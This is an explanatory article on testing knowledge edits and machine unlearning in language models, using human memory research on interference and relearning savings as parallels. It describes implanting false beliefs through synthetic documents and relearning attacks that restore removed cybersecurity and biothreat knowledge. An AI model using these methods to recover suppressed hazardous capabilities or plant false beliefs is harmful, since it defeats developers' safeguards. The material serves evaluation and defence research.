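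In 1959 Barnes and Underwood tested whether learning a new answer weakens the old one, or whether the old one keeps its full strength and only loses out to the new one at recall, as psychologists had first thought. *Short-Term Reductions in Retroactive Inhibition as a Function of Unreinforced Recall* (Delprato, 1968) describes their experiment. People learned adjectives to go with eight nonsense syllables until they got every pair right. They then practised new adjectives for the same syllables for 1, 5, 10 or 20 trials, depending on their group. Everyone then had four minutes to write down both adjectives for each syllable, so the two answers did not have to compete. The more people had practised the second list, the fewer adjectives they could recall from the first. The loss was gradual, and people who knew the second list well could still recall more than half of the first.

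Barnes and Underwood's result persuaded many psychologists that learning the second list weakens memory of the first. Delprato found that this weakening can't fully explain the forgetting. When people repeatedly tried to recall the first list without being told the answers, they later recalled more of it, so some of the missing answers must still have been in memory. Delprato also found some forgetting when the second list had different cues and answers. A likely reason is that the setting of the experiment acts as a cue that both lists share.

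In *Does sleep protect memories against interference?* (2020), recall of the first answers fell by 16.9 per cent after people learned second answers if they had slept between the two rounds of learning, and by 14.6 per cent if they had stayed awake.

Recalling some items can also make others harder to remember. In 1994 Michael Anderson, Robert Bjork and Elizabeth Bjork had people study pairs such as "fruit–orange" and "fruit–banana", then practise recalling only some of them. People later recalled fewer of the unpractised fruits than of items from categories they had not practised at all. This effect is called retrieval-induced forgetting. One explanation is that people suppress competing memories when they try to recall something. A 2014 meta-analysis by Kou Murayama and colleagues largely supported this explanation, though the results depended on how researchers tested people. *Does retrieving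 a memory insulate it against memory inhibition?* (2020) reports a similar effect when people learned two answers to each cue. The more often they recalled the second answer, the fewer first answers they could give, even when tested with a new cue unrelated to the second answer.

This finding is a poor guide to a frozen model, since recall doesn't change its weights. Interference between paired lists is more useful because it comes from learning, and editing is a form of learning.

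### Why a network forgets faster than a person

People and networks differ greatly in how much old knowledge they lose when they learn something new. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, reviews the 1989 experiments by Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen that revealed this difference. McCloskey and Cohen taught a small neural network 17 sums that involved adding one, then 17 that involved adding two. Within five trials on the second set, its score on the first fell from 100 to 20 per cent. The score was 1 per cent after ten trials and zero by the fifteenth.

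McCloskey and Cohen also gave a network a version of Barnes and Underwood's task. The network lost nearly all of the first list before it could give any correct answers from the second.

O'Reilly and McClelland (2000), in *The Importance of Modeling for the Future of Molecular Studies*, attribute such losses to interference, which is greater when two memories share more weights and when the network learns faster. Both conditions apply to a direct edit, which changes shared weights all at once.

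A toy memory with two weights can show the first principle. It scores each landmark by multiplying each number in the landmark's key by the matching weight and adding the results. A positive score favours Paris and a negative one favours Rome. Suppose the weights are 1 and 0.5. The Louvre's key is (0.6, 0.8), so its score is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.

An editor now wants the Tower's score to be −1. The smallest change that does this lowers the first weight from 1 to −1 and leaves the second unchanged.

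| Landmark | Key | Score before | After the smallest edit | After an edit that protects the Louvre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | (1, 0) | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Louvre | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | −0.2 | 1 |
| Notre-Dame | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

The smallest edit also makes the memory place the Louvre in Rome. The Louvre's score falls by 1.2, which is the change in the Tower's score (2) times the overlap between the two keys (0.6). With an overlap of 0.3, a score of 1 would fall only to 0.4. The memory would still answer "Paris", so a tester who checked only the answers would miss the damage.

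The last column uses the weights −1 and 2, which give the right answer for both the Tower and the Louvre. So the memory could store both facts, and the first edit did harm only because it didn't account for the Louvre. Training on the two facts together would find these weights, and so would a method like AlphaEdit if the Louvre were among the keys it protects. But this edit has to change the weights more, and it changes the answer for Notre-Dame, which the smallest edit did not. A real model's keys contain thousands of numbers, which makes it easier to keep facts separate, but the model also has far more facts to protect.

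Removing the overlap altogether would have a drawback, because French notes that networks with less overlap between memories are worse at generalizing to new examples. He also reports that networks first trained on a random sample from a subject with regular patterns could learn more about it without catastrophic interference. This agrees with McClelland's result for new animals that fit what a network has already learned.

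### Which facts an edit harms

In *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025) looked for features that distinguish the facts an edit damages from those it leaves intact. They trained six small models on invented facts about 200 entities and 50 relations, so they knew exactly what each model had learned. They then edited the models with ROME and tested the other facts.

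After an edit, answers stayed the same at least 99 per cent of the time for facts with the same relation but a different subject, and only 17 to 57 per cent of the time, depending on the model, for other facts about the same subject. ROME's design explains much of this difference. ROME takes its key from the last token of the subject, before the model has read which fact is being requested. A prompt that begins "The Eiffel Tower" therefore triggers the edit whether the rest of the prompt is about the tower's city or its height.

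The usual specificity score tests whether the model still gives the correct locations of other landmarks. Those facts share the edit's relation, and facts of that kind survived best in these models, so the score may understate the damage.

Among facts about the edited subject, the ones that broke tended to have relations similar to the edited relation. Broken facts had a higher average similarity than the rest in all six models; in one model, the averages were 0.59 and 0.49. After editing the Tower's location, a tester should therefore worry more about the nationality of its builders than about its height.

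Takahashi and colleagues also report more harm to facts whose answers lie in a crowded region, where the model represents many other answers in nearly the same way. The evidence for this is weaker, because the difference was sometimes tiny (0.6236 against 0.6220) and went the other way in one of the six models. Crowding may still be a reason to include a few dates and numbers among the control facts, but it doesn't reliably predict damage.

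In models where a few entities had most of the connections, as in real life, editing a well-connected entity did more harm overall (correlations of 0.82 to 0.94). Part of the reason may be that an edit mostly damages facts about its own subject, and a well-connected subject has more facts to damage. Whatever the reason, an edit to the Eiffel Tower puts more facts at risk than an edit to an obscure radio mast.

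### Adding a fact and contradicting one

Whether an edit contradicts something the model knows may matter even more. In *In Praise of Stubbornness*, Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 small on 2,000 facts and then on 1,000 new ones that didn't conflict with them, many about invented people. The model still got about 93 per cent of the original facts right. When they let only rarely used neurons change, it got more than 98 per cent right.

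The researchers then trained the model on statements that contradicted the 1,000 newer facts. Accuracy on the original 2,000 facts, which were unrelated to the newer ones, fell below 60 per cent, even when only 10 to 100 facts changed. Restricting the update to rarely used neurons no longer prevented the damage. GPT-2 XL and GPT-J showed the same pattern.

In people, learning a second answer to a cue mainly harms memory of the first answer. Here the harm spread to facts with different cues, much as it did in McCloskey and Cohen's network.

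The comparison is imperfect. With ordinary finetuning, the model needed twice as many passes through the data to learn contradictory facts, and more training can do more damage by itself. But when the researchers used the same training settings for both kinds of fact, the contradictory ones still did much more harm. The contradictions also came after an extra round of training, so the model had gone longer without seeing the original facts. Finally, the models are old and small by current standards, and the size of the effect may be quite different in a large one.

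Clemente and colleagues could tell in advance which statements would cause a conflict. They used a simple classifier to sort statements into known, new and contradictory, based on the model's activations and gradients, and it was right 94.7 per cent of the time for ordinary GPT-2. A developer with thousands of edits to make could use a similar classifier to choose the riskiest ones for closer testing.

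### Right answers with less confidence

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 80 per cent of the answers to which it gives a probability of 80 per cent should be correct. Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models*, measured calibration before and after editing in ten models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They sorted answers into ten groups by probability, subtracted each group's accuracy from its average probability, and averaged the differences, weighting them by group size. A negative score means the model is underconfident. A model that answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly but gives its answers an average probability of 60 per cent scores −0.3.

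On reworded questions about the edited facts, models edited with ROME were usually less confident, relative to their accuracy, than unedited models. The same was true of models given the new fact only in their prompt, so damaged weights can't be the whole cause. Hasegawa and colleagues suggest that editing methods stop once the new answer is much more probable than the alternatives, whether or not its probability matches how often the model will be right. Training on people's preferences pushed models towards overconfidence, which partly offset the underconfidence in chat models.

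Hasegawa and colleagues tested only the edited facts, so their results don't show whether other facts lose confidence too. Takahashi's measurements give a reason to suspect that they do. Takahashi calculated how strongly each edit pushed on the edited layer's output for other facts. Almost all facts that shared only the relation with the edited fact kept their answers, but the push on them was between a fifth and four-fifths as strong as on facts about the same subject. As with the Louvre in the toy memory, which had an overlap of 0.3, one more push in the same direction could change their answers.

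### Long runs of edits

The small side effects of many edits can add up. Suppose each edit moves a model 1 per cent of the way towards changing its answer about an unrelated fact. If every edit pushes in the same direction, 100 edits will change the answer. If the directions are random, the pushes partly cancel and their typical total grows with the square root of the number of edits, so 100 edits move the model about 10 per cent of the way and changing the answer takes about 10,000. Edits that relocate many Paris landmarks to Rome are closer to the first case than unrelated corrections are.

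This simple calculation leaves out how each edit changes the model that the next one works on, but it does suggest why a method can look safe for a long time and then fail. AlphaEdit fits this pattern. In Suresh and Hariharan's reproduction, it held up for thousands of successive edits before it got worse, although specificity in one model had already fallen.

Older methods such as ROME and MEMIT fail sooner. Clemente and colleagues note that both deteriorate over a series of edits, although most published scores come from one edit at a time. Takahashi and colleagues cite 2024 research in which even a single edit could make a model collapse and lose the ability to do other tasks. No number of edits is therefore safe for every method and model.

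### When the new fact turns up elsewhere

Interference can also include intrusions, where the edited fact appears in answers to unrelated questions. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, trained models on one odd text at a time from a set of 1,320. One text claimed that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, a model also used "vermilion" for sand, polluted water and human skin.

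Sun and colleagues measured this by comparing the probability of the key word before and after training, on prompts unrelated to the text. The effect was strongest on prompts about the same kind of thing. Learning about vermilion affected other prompts about colour much more than prompts about jobs or countries.

The best predictor of intrusions was how surprising the key word was beforehand. Key words tended to spread if the model had given them a probability below about 1 in 1,000 in their original sentence, and mostly didn't otherwise. Three exposures were enough to produce this pattern, even with 20 rounds of other training between exposures. Putting the text in the prompt instead of training on it produced a much weaker effect.

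An unedited model would assign a very low probability to "Rome" after "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", so making this edit with ordinary training is likely to cause intrusions. An edit that names a new chief executive who was already a well-known candidate should be less likely to cause them.

One remedy is to make the new fact less surprising. Sun and colleagues rewrote texts to lead up to the key word through intermediate ideas, which reduced intrusions by a median of 75 per cent in Google's PaLM 2 and about 50 per cent in small Gemma and Llama models. Discarding the largest 8 per cent of the weight changes and keeping the rest worked better in PaLM 2, although nobody knows why. It reduced intrusions by a median of 96 per cent, and the model still remembered the text.

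Synthetic document finetuning has the same problem on a larger scale. Slocum and colleagues implanted in a model a false account of how the drug Relyvrio won approval as a treatment for the nerve disease ALS. The model then mentioned Relyvrio when asked how American regulators assess drugs for rare neurological diseases, and could even mention it when giving advice about a career in healthcare policy.

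The reason is that a model trained only on documents about Relyvrio learns that text is usually about Relyvrio. Slocum's training mix reduces this tendency by including ordinary web pages and by putting a tag on each document. The tag is part of the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict it, so it learns to bring up the subject after the tag rather than everywhere. Even with both measures, Slocum's models mentioned the implanted subject somewhat more often than the original model did.

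Training on 8,000 documents instead of 40,000 also reduced intrusions, but it weakened the belief. Researchers sometimes leave out both the tag and the web pages when they want a fact to influence a model's behaviour in later tests. Making a model use a fact more readily tends to make it use the fact where it doesn't belong.

### Choosing control facts for the Eiffel Tower

A tester should choose control facts at several distances from the edit, since a single average can hide heavy damage to facts near the edit. The controls should exclude facts that ought to change, such as the Tower's country.

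| Distance from the edit | Example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Same subject, similar relation | Which country did the Eiffel Tower's builders come from? | France |
| Same subject, different relation | How tall is the Eiffel Tower? | 330 metres |
| Different subject, same relation, same old answer | Which city is the Louvre in? | Paris |
| Different subject, same relation, different answer | Which city is Big Ben in? | London |
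| Distant | What is the chemical symbol for gold? | Au |
| No fact involved | Suggest a city for a dentists' conference | Any suitable city |

The last row tests for intrusions. A few answers of "Rome" are normal, so the tester should also count how often the unedited model gives that answer. The Colosseum is a poor control fact here because it is in Rome, so an edit that pushes every answer towards Rome can only make the model look more accurate on it.

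Each group needs many facts. If none of 100 control facts breaks, the true rate of damage could still be as high as about 3 per cent. Lowering that limit to 0.3 per cent takes about 1,000 facts with no breakage. With AlphaEdit, the control facts should not come from the Wikipedia sample that the method protects, or the test will underestimate the damage.

For every fact that the unedited model gets right, the tester should record whether the answer is right and the probability of the right answer, both before and after the edit. Suppose the model is asked where the Louvre is, and the probability of "Paris" falls from 90 to 55 per cent while that of "Rome" rises from 1 to 30 per cent. The answer is still right, but the edit has clearly affected this fact. For intrusions, the tester should report the probabilities themselves as well as their ratio, because a rise from 0.01 to 0.2 per cent is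 a twentyfold increase that few users would notice.

This test needs a control edit, just as paired-list experiments need control pairs. The tester can take a fresh copy of the model and use the same method to give an invented tower a location in Rome, which adds a fact without contradicting one. If both edits do equal damage, the method is probably the cause. If only the Eiffel Tower edit does damage, the likely causes are the conflict with what the model had learned and the number of other facts attached to the Tower.

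When a developer plans many edits, the tester should repeat the whole test with the same control facts after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 of them, making the edits in the order and batches that the developer will use. Average probability may start to fall well before answers change, so a fall can serve as an early warning. It helps to decide in advance how large a fall is acceptable, and to save a copy of the model at each stage so that the developer can go back to it.

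The developer's next step depends on the pattern of damage. If the model gets only other facts about the Tower wrong, the developer can try a method that protects those facts, or include them in the training documents. If the model starts to associate other Paris landmarks with Rome, facts about those landmarks need the same protection. Falling confidence in unrelated facts, such as the symbol for gold, is more serious because it suggests general damage that repairing individual facts won't fix. The developer should then return to the last undamaged copy and make fewer or smaller changes. If the model keeps mentioning Rome when nobody asked about the Tower, the training mix probably needs more ordinary text or fewer documents about the move.

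## Testing removal by teaching the fact again

A relearning test briefly retrains an edited model on the removed fact and measures how quickly the fact comes back. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome may never answer "Paris" again, however the question is worded. But if it still holds a trace of the old fact, it should learn "Paris" faster than a model that was never trained on the Tower's location. Psychologists have used the same idea since the nineteenth century to find memories that people can't show in any other way.

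### Savings

The method comes from the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, who tested his own memory and published the results in 1885 in *Memory*. He learned lists of nonsense syllables until he could recite them, waited, and then learned them again. Savings are the share of the original effort that he no longer needed:

savings = (first cost − relearning cost) / first cost

Learning and relearning can be measured in time or repetitions. If a list takes 20 minutes to learn and 15 to relearn, savings are 0.25. *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure* explains that savings are 0 if relearning takes as long as learning did, and 1 if the person still knows the whole list.

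Ebbinghaus's savings fell from 58 per cent after about 20 minutes to 34 per cent after a day and 21 per cent after 31 days. *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve* (Murre and Dros, 2015) reports similar results from one person who spent 70 hours learning and relearning lists.

In 1978 Thomas Nelson reported savings even for items that people could not recognise. However, people may relearn an old item quickly just because its parts are familiar. *A comparison of recognition and savings as retrieval measures* (Groninger and Groninger, 1980) re-examined Nelson's finding with a design that deals with this problem. People learned 20 number-noun pairs and took recall and recognition tests two to four weeks later. They then relearned the pairs they had missed, but some of the numbers now had a different noun. The numbers and nouns were familiar either way, so faster relearning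 of the unchanged pairs would mean that some memory of the pairing itself had survived.

Nelson's result suggests that an edited model could fail every recall and recognition question about the old fact and still hold a trace of it that only retraining would reveal.

### When people try to forget

Unlearning trains a model not to give an answer, so the nearest human comparison is deliberate forgetting. In directed forgetting experiments, people study a list, are told to forget it, and then study a second list. They later recall fewer words from the first list than people told to remember both, but they usually recognise those words about as well. Edward Geiselman, Robert Bjork and David Fishman found in 1983 that the instruction to forget also reduced recall of words that people had rated for pleasantness without trying to learn them. This suggests that the instruction makes the whole list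 harder to retrieve.

*CoME* (Jung, Seo and colleagues, 2025) cites this research as a parallel for its editing method, which subtracts a component tied to the old answer while writing in the new one. Adding this step to MEMIT raised generalization from 88.6 to 91.1 per cent after 10,000 edits to GPT-J, but such scores can't show whether the old answer is gone.

Michael Anderson and Collin Green tested a more active kind of suppression in 2001. People learned word pairs such as "ordeal–roach", then saw some of the first words again and either recalled the partner or tried to keep it out of mind. After many attempts to keep a word out of mind, they later recalled it less often than words they had not practised at all. John Bulevich and colleagues failed to find the effect in three experiments in 2006, but a 2021 meta-analysis by Davide Stramaccia and colleagues found a modest average effect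 in healthy people.

### Relearning one fact can restore another

In early work on neural networks, retraining a network on some of what it had lost also helped it recover the rest, which savings alone would not predict. Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski taught a small network to link written words with meanings, damaged its connections, and retrained it on most of the words. The network also improved on the words they had left out. Hinton and David Plaut found in 1987 that the same thing can happen after interference. Their network learned one set of associations and then a second set that disrupted the first, and rehearsing a few of the old associations restored all of them.

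This could be ordinary generalization, in which retraining on some items teaches the network something that helps with the rest. In 1998, Paul Atkins and Jaap Murre separated generalization from recovery of the original learning. Networks with a hidden layer (one between input and output) recovered items that were not retrained, even when retraining on the others could not have taught them. The weights also moved back towards the values they had after the original learning.

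In 2001, James Stone and colleagues found a similar effect in people. Their subjects learned the positions of letters on a scrambled keyboard, forgot some of them, and then relearned a few. They also improved on positions they had not relearned.

A toy model shows how shared weights can cause this. Suppose the strength of each fact is its own weight multiplied by a "gate" that all the facts share. In the original model, the gate and every weight are 1. An unlearning method could reduce every fact's strength to 0 by setting the gate to 0 and leaving the weights at 1. A model that never learned the facts has a gate of 1 but weights of 0. We then retrain both models on one fact, in small steps, until its strength is 1, and measure the strength of a second fact that was not part of the retraining.

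| Model | Second fact's own weight | Gate before | Second fact's strength before | Gate after | Second fact's strength after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Never taught | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.27 | 0 |

Before retraining, the two models give identical answers. In the unlearned model, the easiest way to restore the first fact is to reopen the gate, which also restores the second. Widening the gate in the other model doesn't restore the second fact, because that model doesn't store it.

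A tester can therefore teach the model a removed fact again and measure how quickly it relearns the fact, as Ebbinghaus did with his own memory. The tester can also teach it some of the removed facts and check whether others return.

### A saving tied to one fact

In *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, Zhou (2026) ran a close equivalent of Nelson's experiment on a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Zhou invented 576 facts, left out any the model could already guess, and then gave different copies of the model different histories with the same fact.

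| History | Examples of what the model read |
|---|---|
| Learned | Myrorak's element is zoridium. |
| Control | Myrorak's registry code is R-alpha. Dalooq's element is zoridium. |
| Wrong | Myrorak's element is queltrium. |

The control copy was trained on the name and the answer as often as the learned copy was, but never together. Zhou rotated the facts so that each one appeared in every history.

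All the copies then trained on the same stream of about 3,000 new facts, with no repeats of the old ones. After 100 steps, Zhou taught each original fact again with two new sentences. Zhou measured how much the odds of the right answer, compared with seven other possible answers, rose over the first 16 weight updates. Subtracting each copy's starting level kept higher starting odds from counting as faster learning.

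On 192 facts that Zhou had kept out of all the earlier tuning, the learned copies gained 0.177 nats more than the control copies. A nat is a unit on the natural logarithm scale, so the odds of the right answer rose by about 19 per cent more. The advantage appeared in all three training runs (0.160, 0.209 and 0.162), and each run's confidence interval excluded zero.

The copies with the wrong-answer history test whether the model had simply become better at answering questions about Myrorak's element. They did no better than the controls (a difference of −0.002), so practice with the question doesn't seem to explain the result. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the wrong answer may have interfered with learning the right one and hidden a benefit from practice. When Zhou repeated the main comparison in this three-way experiment, the advantage was 0.170, but only two of the three confidence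 intervals excluded zero.

Zhou also expressed the result in training updates. A copy that had never seen a fact needed about 3.7 to 4.0 updates to give the right answer a 90 per cent probability among the eight options. Learned copies needed about 0.69 fewer updates than control copies, a reduction of roughly 18 per cent. This figure is less certain than the main result because the facts the model had never seen were a separate set.

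The forgetting in this experiment was only partial, as the learned copies still led the controls by about 0.4 nats just before relearning. Their relearning advantage remained after two statistical adjustments for this lead, but both adjustments rely on assumptions about how copies with no lead would have behaved. Zhou also tried a harsher method that cut the lead to about 0.09 nats, but it did so by damaging the model so badly that it could no longer predict ordinary text. Zhou excluded those results because savings can't be interpreted in a model that damaged.

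We therefore can't conclude from this study that a completely forgotten fact leaves a trace, or that larger models behave the same way. But it does show that a model's answers can be a poor guide to what it retains. Between steps 50 and 250, the lead shrank and then partly recovered, while the relearning advantage stayed between 0.18 and 0.21 nats.

### Traces of a forgotten language

In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) studied more complete forgetting, in people adopted as young children by families from another country who no longer speak or understand their first language. Korean-born adoptees in Sweden and the Netherlands relearn the sounds of Korean faster than other people do, but those in Sweden did worse than non-adopted Swedish speakers at judging Korean grammar.

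The researchers imitated this history in speech recognition models by training them on one language and then switching abruptly to another. A model trained on German and then French soon lost its German. Its accuracy at predicting the next piece of a German sentence fell to 25.9 per cent, about the same as with scrambled audio (25.4 per cent). Its French became as good as that of a model trained only on French.

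When Plantinga and colleagues taught the model German again, it reached 70 per cent accuracy in 14.3 per cent fewer steps than the French-only models. It also needed 12.8 per cent fewer steps than models that had begun with English, so the benefit came mainly from having learned German before rather than from having learned two languages. Much of the advantage depended on the earliest layers, which process basic features of sound. Swapping these layers with those of a French-only model narrowed the gap more than swapping any others.

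The surviving ability was a low-level skill rather than a fact. This matters for tests of unlearning, because a model may relearn a topic quickly by using general skills that nobody tried to remove. For example, a model that has unlearned a set of facts about Paris retains general knowledge of French names and of how people write about monuments. The comparison model needs the same skills, as the English-first models had in this experiment.

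### What comes back after unlearning

Yang, Kim and colleagues (*Erase or Hide?*, 2025) used several methods to make models unlearn facts about celebrities, such as which country they come from. They then retrained each model on 10 per cent of the forgotten facts and tested it on the rest. The table gives some of their results for Llama 3.2 3B. Accuracy on the forgotten facts was 91.9 per cent before unlearning and zero after.

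| Unlearning method | Forgotten facts it got right without retraining on them | Accuracy on facts it should have kept |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, for comparison | not applicable | 89.2 per cent |
| Gradient ascent | 68.4 per cent | 58.4 per cent |
| RMU | 52.6 per cent | 77.8 per cent |
| NPO | 18.3 per cent | 77.6 per cent |
| SSIUU, the researchers' own method | 14.8 per cent | 84.7 per cent |

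The last column gives scores from before the retraining. The ranking can change with the model and the share of facts retrained. With Qwen 2.5, raising that share from 10 to 30 per cent increased recovery after NPO from 23.3 to 47.9 per cent, but it made almost no difference with Llama. Some of the recovered answers may also be lucky guesses, which are hard to rule out because nearly every language model was trained on text about these celebrities.

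To find out why so much returned, Yang and colleagues estimated how strongly each neuron pushed the model towards or away from a forgotten answer. The standard methods strengthened the pushes away more than they weakened the pushes towards it. The original knowledge remained, but new activity suppressed it, as the closed gate did in the toy model. Their own method penalises this suppression, so training has to weaken the original knowledge instead.

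Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, measured recovery on a multiple-choice test of cybersecurity knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B scored 57.6 per cent originally and 28.7 per cent after RMU. The researchers retrained the model on four-fifths of the unlearned material, which they had chosen to overlap as little as possible with the rest, and then tested it on the remaining fifth. It scored 54.6 per cent. The share of the lost accuracy that returned is:

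recovery = (score after relearning − score after unlearning) / (original score − score after unlearning)

Here that is 25.9 / 28.9, or about 90 per cent.

Xiao and colleagues trace this to the geometry of a model's activations. Most of the variation between texts lies along a few directions that many facts share, and unlearning mainly changes the model along these directions. Retraining on any part of the material reverses the change along the same directions, and in many cases it undid more than 90 per cent of it. Their best method combines an earlier technique with unlearning aimed at less widely shared directions. With this method, the model's accuracy rose from 25.9 per cent before retraining to 31.6 per cent after it, a recovery of 18 per cent of the lost accuracy by the same formula.

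Results on other material are similar. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) tested a version of Llama 2 that had learned invented biographies. The model quickly relearned the biographies after gradient ascent, NPO, or training to say that it didn't know. After the paper's own method, the model resisted relearning for longer, but not as well as a model retrained without the biographies. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that removed knowledge can return even when the later training is unrelated to it.

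### Why one recovery score isn't enough

A low recovery score is evidence that the knowledge is gone only if the model can still learn. If unlearning damages a model so badly that it can't learn anything from a short retraining, its recovery score will be close to zero whether or not the knowledge is gone.

Such damage is common. In *ShadowBench* (2026), gradient ascent appeared to remove knowledge from Llama 3 8B, but accuracy on control questions also fell from 100 to 48.4 per cent. The model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose twelvefold. The same method barely affected indirect knowledge in Qwen3 8B on one measure.

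The damage can also be limited to one subject area. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) found in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* that RMU left Llama 3.1 8B as good as before at predicting general text, but raised its perplexity about a hundredfold on harmless text from the same field as the removed material. Damage doesn't always prevent recovery, however. In Yang's experiment, gradient ascent harmed the model's other knowledge most, and the removed knowledge also came back most after it. The tester therefore has to measure directly how well the model can learn, by teaching it new facts about the same subject.

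High recovery is ambiguous too, because some facts are easy for any model to learn or guess. *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) argues that researchers should compare an unlearned model with a reference model trained the same way but without the removed data. The unlearned model should be able to do anything the reference model can, even if that ability is close to what the developer wanted to remove.

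A reference model is an imperfect standard. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) points out that the remaining data may contain hints about what the developer removed, and that a single reference model reflects only one way of training. Training runs also differ by chance. Zhou had planned to treat two models as equivalent if a measure of the distance between their answers was below 0.03, but models with the same history and different random seeds differed by 0.04.

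The comparison can also give different results for the same method. In *UNO*, Mandal and Gottwald (2025) made image generators unlearn handwritten digits or facial features, then compared them with generators that had never seen the removed pictures. The unlearned models relearned facial features faster than the comparison models learned them, which suggests that they still held information about those features. They relearned digits more slowly, which Mandal and Gottwald take as a sign of success. But the method may instead have damaged the models or left them with a tendency to avoid the digit.

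### Relearning the Tower's location

For a single edited fact, the tester can adapt the re-paired items from the human experiments. The tester makes two copies of the edited model and, using the same sentences and settings, teaches one that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and the other that it is in Madrid. Both copies have to overcome "Rome", but only Paris was the answer before the edit. The tester then repeats the comparison with an invented tower that an identical edit has placed in Rome, because "Paris" may be easier to teach for any tower.

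The made-up result below shows how many updates it takes before the model assigns the taught city 90 per cent of the probability among ten cities, on questions worded differently from the training sentences.

| Subject | Updates to learn Paris | Updates to learn Madrid | Saving for Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | 12 | 30 | 60 per cent |
| Invented tower | 27 | 30 | 10 per cent |

The invented tower shows that about 10 points of the saving have nothing to do with the old fact. The other 50 suggest that the edit left a trace of it. The tester should also record each city's probability before retraining. If Paris is already much more probable than Madrid, the old fact is detectable without retraining, and the higher starting probability will shorten relearning. Zhou's method of measuring gains from the starting point helps account for that difference.

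A model can learn one fact in a handful of updates, so the tester should use small training steps and check the model after each of the first few. The tester should also try several learning rates, because one that is too low or too high can hide a remaining trace of the fact, and repeat the test over many edited facts and several random seeds.

If a developer has unlearned many facts, the tester can instead teach some of them again and test the rest. The facts taught should not provide clues to the facts tested. For example, a model that relearned that the Eiffel Tower stands beside the Seine could infer that it is in Paris without recovering the unlearned fact. A matching set of invented facts shows how many answers the model can guess after the same amount of training.

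In either version, the tester should also measure how quickly the model learns new facts about the same subject, and compare its speed with that of a model that never had the removed knowledge.

| Relearning the removed facts | Learning new facts | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Faster than the comparison model | About the same | The old knowledge is still there |
| About the same | About the same | The test found no trace |
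| Slower | Slower | The model is damaged, so the test is uninformative |
| Slower | About the same | The model may be suppressing the old answer |

The second row is the best result an edit can get, but it applies only to the amount and kind of retraining the tester tried. A longer or better-designed attempt might still succeed. Retraining also puts the knowledge back, so the tester should work on a copy and delete the copy afterwards if the facts are private or dangerous.

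### Suppressing, copying and leaving out

One obvious way to make a model match one that never knew the facts is to train it directly to do so. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this under nearly ideal conditions in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one small model on English and Korean text and another, which they call the oracle, on English alone. They then trained the first model to give the same predictions as the oracle on both languages, until the two were almost indistinguishable. When they taught both models Korean, the first learned it much faster than the oracle. They got the same result when the skills to remove were multiplication and division.

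This is strong evidence against judging removal by a model's answers, because the unlearning target was nearly ideal. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (Rupa and Andy, 2026) offers weaker evidence. It examined a model that had learned to imitate one that had never memorised a text. The imitating model stopped reciting the text, but a linear probe could still detect memorisation with 92.2 per cent accuracy. The result is weaker because, on a similar measure for one of the paper's models, random labels reached 92.9 per cent in about one test in 20.

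Lee and colleagues had more success when they trained a new model, starting from random weights, to imitate the oracle. It learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. The new model was trained only on the oracle's predictions, so it couldn't pick up knowledge that stays hidden in the old weights. Training one model on another's predictions is called distillation, and developers already use it to make smaller and cheaper models.

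An oracle isn't usually available, so the researchers next distilled models that had gone through ordinary unlearning. This also made relearning much slower, in some cases almost as slow as for a model trained without the material. The result depends on how well the unlearning worked. In arithmetic, RMU left the model with more of the unwanted skill and less of the wanted skill than another method did, and the distilled copy of the RMU model was less resistant to relearning.

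Distillation into a new model takes almost as much computing as training from scratch. Lee and colleagues tried a version that needs less, called UNDO, which shrinks the unlearned model's own weights, mixes in random noise, and then repairs the damage by distillation. Adding more noise made the removal more durable, but the repair then took more computing. At its strongest, UNDO was as resistant to relearning as a model trained on perfectly filtered data and used 60 to 80 per cent of the computing.

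Those results come from models with about 100 million parameters. In Gemma 2 2B, UNDO slowed relearning of a set of hazardous topics, but the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by almost 5 per cent. Lee and colleagues think the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015 per cent as much text as the original training.

The other alternative is never to teach the model the material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out documents related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed about 8 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated tests. They also resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of the missing material. O'Brien and colleagues report that other researchers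 have consistently undone earlier protections within several hundred steps. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either, though it quickly weakened the effect of a method used to suppress the knowledge after training.

A filtered model can still use what it reads. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage with the answer in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. A suppression method, which scrambles a model's activations on the topic, made the model worse at using the passage. Combining filtering with suppression protected against more kinds of attack than either did alone, but no combination withstood an attack that both retrained the model and put a passage in the prompt.

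O'Brien and colleagues also tried to replace the missing knowledge with false information by adding documents in which another model had rewritten the facts incorrectly. This gave no clear benefit over filtering, and it often raised scores on the test of the removed knowledge. They suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better, and that separately written falsehoods did not form a coherent belief. Slocum's synthetic documents, by contrast, all described one consistent world.

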